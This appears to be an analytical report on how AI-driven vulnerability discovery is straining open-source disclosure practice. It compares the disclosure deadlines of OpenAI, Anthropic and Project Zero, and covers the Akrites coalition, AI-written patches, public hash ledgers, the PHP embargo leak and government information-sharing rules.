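Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects. On 28 April, he started a discussion on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using large language models (LLMs). Projects usually handle such reports under embargo, with everyone involved keeping the flaw secret until an agreed date. Stanley was tempted to stop embargoing flaws found by a model, assuming that other people could easily find them too.

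The next day, Stanley said the number of reports was making secrecy harder to keep. His projects' processes were "bursting at the seams", and handling every report in private was causing more embargoes to break by accident, before the fix was ready or distributions had enough warning. Developers were also using public AI services to write fixes for flaws that were still secret, and Stanley worried that the services' operators might train later models on those conversations. If he made reports public at once, more people could help fix the flaws.

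Colleagues gave Stanley several reasons to keep the embargoes. Some operators promise in their business licences that their models won't learn from customers' prompts. New information was taking around six months to reach public models, longer than the 90-day maximum for his projects' embargoes. And finding a flaw with a model takes time and money, so one researcher's success doesn't mean everyone else will repeat it. Stanley decided to keep using embargoes but to remind his colleagues to avoid unnecessary ones.

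Willy Tarreau (2026), another developer in the discussion, had already gone further. He removes unneeded details from the public descriptions of his changes and releases the fixes promptly, because users stay exposed while developers wait. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out that working under embargo brings difficulties that can delay a patch. He also suspected that the message he was answering was AI-written marketing.

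In May, Alan Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, linked to statements from the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used DNS servers, the programs that look up internet addresses. The maintainers were dealing with similar floods and seemed to him to agree with Stanley's first instinct.

A mailing list attracts people with strong views, so this discussion can't show what most maintainers want. The argument about workload also depends on the project. The Linux kernel has many developers who could help with a public report, but publishing a report about a library with two maintainers might bring no help and would give attackers the details.

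By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were also dealing with many poor AI-written reports from other people, which Anthropic gave as a reason for taking care over its own reports.

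AI-generated reports have improved for at least one important project. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, called the early AI reports, from about 18 months before, "appalling". He found Anthropic's reports, including unedited model output, as good as those from people and sometimes better, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Engineers can verify a report right away when it includes a working exploit. But maintainers can't set aside a good report as easily as a bad one, because someone has to fix the flaw.

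### A shared response team

On 25 June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a shared team to handle vulnerability reports about important open-source software. Its founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Red Hat and several banks and telecoms companies. Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that the team would start accepting reports in September.

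Akrites takes in vulnerability reports, checks them, removes duplicates, prepares fixes and coordinates disclosure. Francis Perron (2026), who directs the team, told the oss-security list that by default it would prepare a patch before sending a finding to a project, and that it would try to involve maintainers early. If five companies find the same flaw in a compression library, the maintainer should receive one report and one patch.

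Every report starts out readable only by the team assigned to the case, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. This should reduce the accidental leaks that worried Stanley, but it rules out the public help he hoped to get by opening reports to everyone.

Akrites will also act as "maintainer of last resort", releasing fixes itself for important packages that have no active maintainer. One developer on the list had heard that it would do this whenever a project didn't fix its software fast enough, and objected that the Linux Foundation should support overworked maintainers instead of replacing them. David Wheeler (2026) replied, citing the announcement, that the role is limited to unmaintained packages and that other fixes will go back to the original project on its maintainers' terms.

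Wheeler was right about the announcement, but it doesn't explain how Akrites will decide that a maintainer is inactive. FatFs looks like an easy case, but it is harder to classify a volunteer who answers a third of their emails and releases an update once a year. That volunteer might reasonably resent finding an official-looking rival version of their software online.

Coordinators may also duplicate each other's work. Chainguard, which sells secure versions of open-source software, launched a similar coalition called Athena less than two weeks before Akrites was announced, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites*. Chainguard also joined Akrites, which may help the two coalitions cooperate.

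Removing duplicates saves maintainers time, but most of the backlog is flaws that somebody still has to fix. Akrites will therefore depend on how many engineers its members lend it and whether those engineers know the projects well enough to write patches that maintainers accept. At the launch, the members promised engineers and money but didn't say how many or how much. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, wanted the effort to measure its success by how many patches users install, which is a harder test than how many are published.

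### Money and free scans

Akrites got its first funding from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that gives grants for open-source security. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic and OpenAI announced another $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega, including $2.5 million from AWS. The money is meant for tools, automation, training and other help for projects that can't keep pace with AI-generated reports. That is not much for all open-source software, since it is only about ten times what OpenAI spent on its single scan of the Linux kernel.

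Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund is larger, at $35 million, but it consists of Claude credits. Anthropic will give them to organisations that patch widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, or redesign software to resist whole classes of attack. It planned to begin with a few large grants. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) identified the limit of this approach: "Credits are not maintainers". A foundation with three paid security engineers could do much more with a good model, but a lone volunteer may not have a free evening to set one up.

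Anthropic also offered maintainers free, faster access to the early version of its code-scanning product. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans approved open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers without human review. It uses Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*.

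A core maintainer applies on GitHub with a file describing the project and an isolated environment where the model can test it. The maintainer can also tell the scanner which inputs might come from an attacker, how to rate severity and which kinds of patches would be useful. This should reduce some common errors. For instance, if a program reads its settings from a file that only the owner can change, the maintainer can tell the scanner to treat that file as safe.

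Anthropic had penetration testers assess 97 high and critical findings from an early version, covering 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was invalid. This is a good result, but the assessment didn't cover findings with lower ratings. Anthropic also warns that the reports can still exaggerate severity or contain errors about a project's security assumptions.

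Duplicates may be a bigger problem than false alarms. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). By 2 November, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, it counted 3,225 direct reports. If both figures cover the same reports, Anthropic had dropped about a third of them from its count, and maintainers may have spent time on many of those.

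OSS Scanner won't help the projects furthest behind very much. Anthropic sensibly intends it for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time to investigate more. Maintainers can pause the reports or leave, and an unvalidated finding doesn't start a disclosure deadline. It had still received 116 applications by launch.

### Patches written by AI

If models could write patches that maintainers trusted, they would relieve the shortage of people more directly than money or scans. OpenAI's system generated patches for all 948 of the kernel flaws it validated in its October run, but maintainers still have to review each one. During the ten days of that run, other contributors patched just over 100 kernel flaws of the same general kind. At that pace, the kernel's developers would need about three months to deal with OpenAI's 948, even if they fixed no others.

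A model can write a patch that stops the reported attack and still gets the repair wrong. If a program has room for a 100-character name, a patch that rejects every name over 50 characters prevents the overrun but also rejects valid names. A patch that rejects only 300-character names, the length used in the reported attack, still allows an overrun with 299 characters.

Jeffrey Walton (2026) argued in the oss-security discussion that a project using AI to find and sort flaws needs a comprehensive set of tests. The tests should confirm that the program still accepts what it should and rejects what it should. He thought this mattered more for changes made by AI because people may not review them as closely. Small projects often lack such tests, so their maintainers may have trouble checking patches even though they need the most help with them.

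There is little public evidence of how good AI-written patches are. Anthropic's count of 629 fixes doesn't separate those that maintainers based on Claude's suggestions from those they wrote themselves, and it doesn't show how many suggestions they rejected. Developers could usefully publish the share of AI-written patches that maintainers accept without major changes and the share that later need a second fix. Without such figures, the number of patches a model has generated mainly shows how much there is to review.

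Anthropic requires a person to approve every patch that Claude Security suggests. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, lets Ubuntu Pro subscribers install security patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This can help when attackers may already be looking for a flaw, as they seemed to be with the kernel's networking bug while Ubuntu's fix was still in progress. A bank with spare servers can try such a patch on them first, but a hospital without any has to choose between leaving a known flaw in place and installing a patch that hasn't been fully checked.

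## Setting deadlines and publishing details

A finder that reports a flaw privately also has to decide when to make it public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero have different rules for when to publish. Anthropic and Project Zero both announced shorter deadlines in mid-November 2026.

### The three policies

Under the 22 September 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI doesn't commit to any publication date and usually waits for the vendor or maintainer to agree before publishing. It may publish without their agreement if attackers are using the flaw, if nobody answers, if the vendor isn't dealing with the flaw diligently, or if the law or someone's safety requires it. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI said it had deliberately chosen a rule that suits software developers. It expected its models to find more complex bugs, which might take longer to fix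 properly.

Anthropic currently allows 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. From 1 January 2027 it will allow 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Which rule applies depends on the date of the report. For a high-severity flaw that remains unfixed, the deadline is 31 March 2027 if Anthropic reports it on 31 December 2026, but 31 January 2027 if it reports it a day later.

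Project Zero used to give users an extra 30 days to install a patch before it published the details of a flaw. It ended that practice on 13 November (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The team now publishes the details of every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 |
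|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 60 days, then 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Extension | No deadline to extend | 14 days on request, if the maintainer is making progress | No general extension |
| Flaw already under attack | May publish, with no set date | 7 days, plus 7 if the maintainer is working on a fix | 7 days, under Google's general policy |
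| After a patch | No set delay | Generally waits 30 days before publishing full details | Keeps the original date |

Anthropic and Project Zero can both make exceptions to their deadlines for flaws that cannot be fixed in a month. Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the vendor when a flaw is in critical infrastructure or in the written standard for an internet protocol. A flaw in a standard may require changes to every product that follows it. Project Zero gave extra time for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and may make similar exceptions on rare occasions.

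Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that Anthropic didn't state what deadline those findings follow, though the deadline for findings from OSS Scanner doesn't start until someone validates them. By November, 63% of Anthropic's reports had gone to maintainers without passing through the outside firms. Unless Anthropic's own staff review such reports, the 30-day limit may cover only a minority of the reports it sends.

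### The same flaw under each policy

Suppose a maintainer receives a report of a high-severity flaw in a mail server on 10 February 2027 and doesn't release a patch. If Anthropic reported the flaw, it would publish the details on 12 March. Project Zero would publish on 11 April. OpenAI might publish earlier than either or not at all, so a maintainer who received its report would have no date to plan around.

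If the maintainer releases a patch on day 20 (2 March), Project Zero would still publish on 11 April, giving users 40 days to install the patch before the details came out. Anthropic could announce the flaw as soon as the patch was available, but would generally hold back the full technical details for 30 days, until 1 April. The early patch would therefore delay Anthropic's full publication by 20 days.

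Anthropic's deadline is shorter than Project Zero's, but Anthropic won't always publish first. If the maintainer was close to finishing a patch on 12 March, Anthropic could extend the deadline to 26 March. If the patch came out on 26 March, Anthropic would withhold the full details until 25 April, two weeks after Project Zero's date.

The difference grows in 2028, when Project Zero's limit falls to 30 days. If a patch then came out on day 20, users would have 10 days to install it before details were published, while under Anthropic's policy they would still have 30.

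If attackers were already using the flaw, Anthropic would aim to publish on 17 February, or on 24 February if the maintainer was working on a fix and asked for more time. Project Zero would also aim for 17 February.

### A rule that Project Zero tried before

Project Zero's new rule is close to one it tried in 2020, when it published details of a flaw on day 90 regardless of when the vendor fixed it, though it allowed a 14-day grace period. Willis (2021) explained that the reasoning was that a vendor that wanted users to have more time to install a patch would release it sooner.

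Willis saw no significant change in how quickly vendors developed patches, and vendors kept complaining that Project Zero published details before most users had updated. In 2021 the team therefore moved to "90+30". A vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and if it met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch. For example, if the vendor patched on day 47, the details came out on day 77, according to Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

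Willis meant 90+30 to be a starting point. He thought the team could probably move to 84 days plus 28 in 2022 and keep shortening the periods after that, but the team was still using 90+30 in November 2026. This time Silvanovich has announced dates for the reductions, which makes them harder to put off.

The 2020 trial is a reason to doubt that removing the extra 30 days will speed up patching by itself. It is weaker evidence about the shorter deadlines, because the 2020 limit stayed at 90 days. Other research teams may well copy the change. Several teams, including Facebook's, copied Project Zero's 2020 rule, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

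### How often do others find the same flaw?

Both organisations argue that a flaw is now less likely to stay secret. Anthropic wrote that its old policy assumed a second party was unlikely to find the same flaw independently, and that it now sees this happen more often as models improve. Silvanovich claimed that a flaw reported today puts users at much greater immediate risk than one reported a year ago. Neither published figures on how often flaws are rediscovered.

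The benefit of a shorter deadline depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves. Suppose they have a 5% chance each month. Over 90 days the chance is about 14%, so cutting the deadline to 30 days would avoid at most 9 percentage points of risk. If the monthly chance is 20%, the risk over 90 days is about 49%, and the cut could avoid up to 29 points. The risk falls by these amounts only if the maintainer fixes the flaw by day 30. If the fix would have arrived on day 60, the shorter deadline gives every attacker the details for a month before the flaw is fixed.

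The clearest example of rediscovery is a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity reported that the security firm AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity also found several other cases in which a patch seemed to be older than Anthropic's report. Some of those dates may have been wrong, since Anthropic now has a procedure for correcting patch dates that it published in error.

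The OpenSSL case shows that two teams can find the same flaw around the same time. But both teams were defenders, and OpenSSL gets far more scrutiny than most software. Two groups are less likely to find the same flaw in a little-known library, if only because fewer people are looking.

Anthropic's 1,654 duplicate entries are limited evidence of how often outsiders find the same flaws, because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of its own findings. It records matches with outsiders' reports separately, and its headline figures don't show how often they occur. The duplicates do suggest that similar models searching the same code tend to find the same flaws. An attacker using a different model and different instructions might find fewer of the same flaws.

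Of the 97 OSS Scanner findings that penetration testers assessed, at most about 11% were already known. This figure doesn't measure the risk of rediscovery during an embargo, because some of the known problems may have been public for years.

Evidence of attacks doesn't yet match the alarm. According to Open Source Security (2026), VulnCheck found no year-over-year growth in the number of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, although the number of CVEs had risen sharply. By November, VulnCheck had identified only two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic as exploited. Records of attacks miss those that nobody notices, and maintainers may have fixed many of these flaws before attackers could use them. Still, if the risk from each new flaw had risen as steeply as Silvanovich claimed, some of that increase should eventually appear in VulnCheck's figures.

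It is plausible that rediscovery will become more common, and the OpenSSL collision supports this. But nobody has shown that 30 days is a better response than 45 or 60. Anthropic could help by publishing how many of the flaws it reports are also reported by someone else during the embargo.

### What a patch gives away

Silvanovich's argument about patches has better support. Because a model can quickly work out what a patch repaired, she treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". On that view, waiting 30 days after a patch to publish details leaves defenders with less information without keeping the flaw secret from attackers. It may also persuade defenders that they don't need to hurry to update.

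The server that Google found in November was already turning patches into attacks automatically. Anthropic also turned a known memory flaw in the Linux kernel into an exploit that gave full control of the machine, using a second flaw it found in the process. This took less than a day and cost under $2,000, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

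Even so, Anthropic kept its own 30-day wait between a patch and the full report, to give users time to install the patch. The disagreement is about how much a full report adds to what the patch already reveals. A skilled attacker with a leading model may need only the patch, but the larger group of people with less skill or a weaker model may need the reproduction steps. Attackers have used published details in the past. ITPro reported that they began scanning for vulnerable F5 network equipment shortly after the technical details of several critical flaws came out.

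Defenders need the details too. Willis acknowledged in 2021 that delaying their publication made it harder to judge the risk, test whether the patch worked, look for similar flaws and write rules to detect attacks. A hospital with a security team could use a full report to check its own network, but a clinic without one gets little from it and mostly needs more time to install the patch.

Project Zero's model fits best when the patch is a few changed lines in public code. It fits less well when a vendor releases more than a thousand fixes at once without publishing its source code, because an attacker then has to work out which change repaired which flaw. That work gets easier as AI models get better at reading compiled programs.

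### Too many reports to negotiate

Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old policy, it might have to discuss each flaw with the vendor several times before they agreed on whether it was fixed. Agreement can be hard to reach, particularly if the vendor has switched off the faulty feature rather than repaired it. Silvanovich described these negotiations as "quickly becoming unmanageable".

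A fixed date solves this problem because both sides can automate it. Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed the flaws it reports, but this won't affect when it publishes. This is a good argument for a rule without exceptions, but not for a short deadline, because a fixed 90-day deadline would need just as little negotiation.

Anthropic has kept much more room for discussion, including extensions, agreed reporting rates and disputes over severity. It reported about 21 flaws a day between May and November, so extension requests for even a small proportion of them would create steady work. OpenAI's policy is even harder to run at this scale, because OpenAI may have to judge whether a vendor has been diligent enough before publishing without consent. It could face that decision for each of the 948 kernel flaws from its November announcement.

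### Objections from people who have to write the fixes

Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that Project Zero's change would put more pressure on people who are already struggling. He said software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thought the industry was already well past the point where it could simply patch faster.

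Silvanovich replied that volunteer-run projects were already meeting the new limit. Of the flaws Project Zero reported to them in 2026, they had fixed all but one in less than 30 days, and the other took 31.

That record is impressive, but it may not show how maintainers respond to reports in general. Project Zero reports only flaws with a demonstrated effect on security, and tries to make them easy to reproduce. Silvanovich also didn't say how many reports there were, and a volunteer who can fix one clear report in a month may not be able to fix ten. Anthropic sends far more reports than Project Zero, and at least 61% of the flaws it had reported by late May still had no known patch in November.

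The reports also vary in quality. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had analysed 34 by early November and judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If every report had started a 30-day countdown, he would have had to check those 19 quickly to be sure of reaching the real ones in time. Anthropic is right to exempt unreviewed findings from its new deadlines, and Silvanovich accepted that vendors may treat low-quality reports differently from hers.

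Vendors raised other concerns when Project Zero consulted them. They feared that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes. They also thought that some companies would stop trying because they knew they couldn't meet the deadline. Project Zero therefore introduced the reductions in stages, and vendors have more than a year before the 30-day limit takes effect.

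But the staged schedule doesn't address the vendors' remaining objection, that a tight deadline would make them fix the flaws Project Zero reports ahead of worse ones. A company with one free engineer and two flaws to fix will probably start with the one about to become public, and that will be just as true in 2028. Project Zero hopes that by then vendors will be able to fix all the flaws reported to them quickly, so they won't have to choose.

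Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called the vendors' objection fair, but argued that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. He also pointed out that an organisation that installs patches once a month is now slower than disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. His argument about attackers is persuasive when they are likely to find the flaw anyway, so it depends on the missing rediscovery rate. His point about monthly patching is a problem for deployers, who have no influence over when the vendor ships a patch.

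Project Zero advises vendors to prepare protections that don't depend on a patch, such as temporarily switching off the affected feature. This works when the flaw is in a video format that few people use, but it helps much less when the flaw is in the part of a mail server that receives mail.

### Whether serious flaws should have shorter deadlines

Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because severity affects how much damage attackers can do, but not how likely they are to find the flaw. Silvanovich argued that a vendor may reasonably decide to live with a minor flaw, but that attackers can find it just as easily as a severe one.

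Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement why it treats severe flaws differently. The most likely reason is that it reports flaws of every severity, often many to one project, whereas Project Zero leaves out minor ones. A maintainer who receives reports of three serious flaws and thirty minor ones can use the different deadlines to decide which to fix first.

A critical flaw does more damage than a minor one if attackers find it during the embargo, but also if the finder publishes it without a fix. A shorter deadline for critical flaws therefore helps users only if it leads the maintainer to fix them sooner. If the maintainer is already working as fast as possible, a shorter deadline just exposes users to attack earlier.

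The rule also makes the rating more important, and Claude's ratings have not always been reliable. Help Net Security compared Mythos Preview's ratings of 27 published flaws with those of maintainers and independent scorers. The model rated 23 of them high or critical, while the others rated 17 that high. It rated a flaw in Temporal, a program for managing automated tasks, as critical. Temporal's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need to have a privileged internal credential.

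Anthropic's November figures look better. Its dashboard compares Claude's ratings with those of outside firms for 1,868 findings. For 95 of them, or about 5%, one rating was medium or lower and the other was high or higher, which would have changed the deadline by 15 days. The sample covers only findings listed on Anthropic's public ledger, so it may leave out some of the worst disagreements.

Anthropic usually defers to maintainers on severity, which gives maintainers a reason to rate a flaw "medium" instead of "high" and gain 15 days before the deadline. Project Zero avoids this problem by ignoring severity ratings when it sets deadlines.

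### The public ledger

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unfixed flaw, but it wants to show that it isn't inventing its results. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger of hash commitments, which let readers check that the details it reveals later match what it recorded earlier.

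A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Anthropic uses one called SHA-3-512, which produces 128 characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document that produces the same string.

For each finding, Anthropic writes a document that records the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. It puts the fields in a fixed order and removes spaces between them, so that the same information always produces the same hash. Then it publishes the document's SHA-3-512 hash. When it later releases the document, anyone can compute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

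If the hashes match, the document existed in that form when Anthropic published the hash. Anthropic can't learn in June of a flaw someone else found and then claim that a hash it published in April described that flaw. A short document would be easier to guess, because an outsider could hash the name of every software project until one matched. The descriptions and reproduction steps make such guessing unrealistic.

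The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, that Anthropic found it before anyone else, or that Anthropic told the maintainer. It doesn't prove the date in the ledger either. Anthropic warns that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. Someone who wants to verify the timing needs a dated copy of the ledger from that day.

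Anthropic could also fill a ledger with hashes of worthless findings and reveal only the good ones. It limits this risk by never removing a hash, so the hashes of findings it withdraws or never reveals remain visible. As of 2 November, it had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn, according to Infosecurity Magazine. VulnCheck had counted only two duplicates in September.

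The ledger shows more information as a report progresses. Before Anthropic contacts the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and the commitment date. After that, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date. When the disclosure window closes, it adds the project's name, the type of flaw and a page that usually includes Anthropic's analysis and the document that was hashed.

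Project Zero reveals much more at the start. Since July 2025 it has named the vendor and product and given the deadline within about a week of each report. For instance, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January. Project Zero does this to warn companies that build the affected code into their own products. Willis wanted them to start asking the original vendor for the fix.

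A hash gives those companies no warning. But naming the product also tells attackers where a serious flaw exists, and they could direct a model to search there. Naming macOS probably helps them little, since they already search it, but naming a small library that nobody had thought to examine would help them much more.

### VulnCheck's criticisms of the ledger

Garrity reviewed the ledger in June, about three weeks after Anthropic launched it. Anthropic has since dealt with some of his complaints:

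| Complaint in June | Position in November |
|---|---|
| The ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's April announcement | Anthropic has added it |
| About half the published findings lacked their CVE | The dashboard lists public CVEs and GHSAs beside the findings |
| The ledger gave severity ratings without the measurements behind them | The dashboard still doesn't show them |
| The policy gave conflicting publication dates | Anthropic changed the numbers but kept the conflicting wording |
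| Anthropic had passed its deadline on ten findings without publishing them | Some serious findings were still overdue |
| Only 6.9% of candidates had reached maintainers | The share had risen to 13.4%, but the number not reported had grown from 21,423 to 32,879 |

The CVSS vectors are missing. CVSS is a common scoring system for vulnerabilities, and a vector lists the facts behind a score, such as whether an attacker needs a password or can reach the flaw over a network. Outsiders can see that the Temporal flaw was rated wrongly, but they can't easily tell why. The vector would have shown whether Claude had overlooked the need for a privileged credential.

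The conflict over dates comes from two sentences in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic first promises to publish details after the deadline or after a patch, whichever comes first. It also promises to wait 30 days after a patch is available (45 in the old version) before publishing full technical details. These commitments are consistent if Anthropic means to publish an outline first and the full report later, but the policy should state that directly.

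In November Garrity added that maintainers had fixed only 217 findings, 15 of them since September. He took those numbers from the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patches. Anthropic's guide to the ledger doesn't explain the difference. KIberblick checked VulnCheck's November review against the dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism was valid, but some relied on a reading that Anthropic's figures don't support.

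Garrity's complaint about missed deadlines has held up best. In June he counted 168 more findings that would reach the 90-day limit within a month, and said Anthropic's response would show whether it took its policy seriously. On 16 November Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding high- and critical-severity reports past their deadline, but did not say how many. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, until 16 December for those it notified that day.

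## Sharing findings with other defenders and governments

Before a flaw's publication date, the finder and the maintainer often tell other people about it. Linux distributions need time to prepare their updates. Hosting companies can block attack traffic before their customers patch. A financial regulator may want to know whether one flaw could stop several banks at once, and a government may want to protect its own systems.

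Each recipient can protect systems that the maintainer can't reach, but might also leak the flaw or use it. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. The added risk may be worth taking for a hosting company that protects a million websites, but probably not for a small business that can do nothing until the patch arrives.

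### How the PHP embargo broke down

PHP is the programming language behind most websites. On 11 August 2026 Calif, the start-up that also found the Java flaw, told PHP's maintainers about a way to take over servers remotely. OpenAI independently identified the same cause, and the security company Wiz reported its own findings on 24 August, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. The PHP Foundation and a few partners prepared a fix for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, and kept them secret for about ten weeks.

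The secrecy failed just before the fix was released. On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate, mixed with incorrect information, and the foundation brought the release forward by a day. A video of Calif's demonstration was then published by mistake. On the morning of 21 October, hours before the release, Chainguard published software that already contained the fix. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it.

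Security teams try to prevent such leaks by labelling what they share. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* describes the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels created in 1999 that tell each recipient who else may see the information. Red limits it to the people in the conversation, while green allows sharing within the wider security community. The labels aren't legally binding, and they work only if they stay attached to the message. A forum user who helped break the PHP embargo hadn't known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

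A recipient can also reveal a flaw by defending against it too early. If a large network starts blocking a certain kind of request, attackers can test which requests still get through and work out what the rule detects. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* accused another, unnamed provider of doing this during the PHP embargo. Fastly competes with other providers of such protection, so it has an interest in the argument, and the other provider's customers may have welcomed the early protection.

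One of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix came out, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws, and the known leaks all came later. Someone told about the flaws in advance may have leaked them, which would be a reason to tell fewer people. The attacker may also have found them independently, as several research teams had, and in that case there would be a stronger argument for warning more defenders sooner.

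### Glasswing's confidentiality terms

Anthropic's Glasswing partners, about 50 organisations at the time, initially had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, the partners had asked for confidentiality themselves because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became known. The rule evidently let vendors patch their own products, since Palo Alto Networks had publicly credited Mythos with finding flaws in its software.

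The rule caused more difficulty when a partner found a flaw that affected other organisations. Suppose a large bank discovered a serious flaw in a payments program that 300 smaller banks also used. The smaller banks could have switched off the affected feature if they had known about the flaw, but under the terms, the large bank could not tell them.

In May 2026 Anthropic began letting Glasswing partners disclose their membership and share findings, tools, code and advice with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Partners must still follow responsible-disclosure norms. The large bank could therefore warn the others to switch off the feature, but it shouldn't post a working exploit while the vendor is writing a fix.

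Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation "from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He wanted OpenAI and other competitors to follow the same principle. Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, at the request of Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. TNW reported, without giving a source, that regulators had privately pressed for looser terms.

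A regulator needs this information because it can see a risk that no single bank can. If ten banks each report a flaw in the same supplier's software, the regulator knows that one attack could affect all ten. A bank that sees only its own systems may treat the flaw as a local problem.

The new terms let partners share findings but don't require them to. Quartz reported that partners decide what to pass on. The large bank can now warn the 300 smaller ones, but it could also stay silent because it fears a leak or its lawyers object. TNW pointed out that smaller organisations still depend on what partners choose to tell them, since the change gave nobody else access to the model.

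### Executive Order 14409

The US government set up its own channels through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Separate parts of the order cover software flaws and early access to the models that find them.

The order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities within 30 days, in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning so that participants didn't all search the same code. It would also check their findings and decide which patches should come first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily.

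The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities exceed a threshold set by a classified test. The director of the NSA decides which models meet it. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The period in an earlier draft of the order was 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

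Under agreements that predate the order, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new order brings in the NSA and gives the government a part in choosing who gets access next.

Under the framework, developers would "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The order contains no criteria for choosing them, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted. It also doesn't specify who would decide if a developer wanted to admit a foreign telephone company and officials objected. The order rules out using these provisions to impose a licensing requirement, so in principle the developer could admit the company anyway.

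In practice a developer might be reluctant to do so. The administration had made Anthropic take its Mythos and Fable models offline temporarily in June, so companies knew the government could interrupt access by other means. Anthropic now reviews every new application for its highest access tier with the US government, which is close to the joint selection the order describes.

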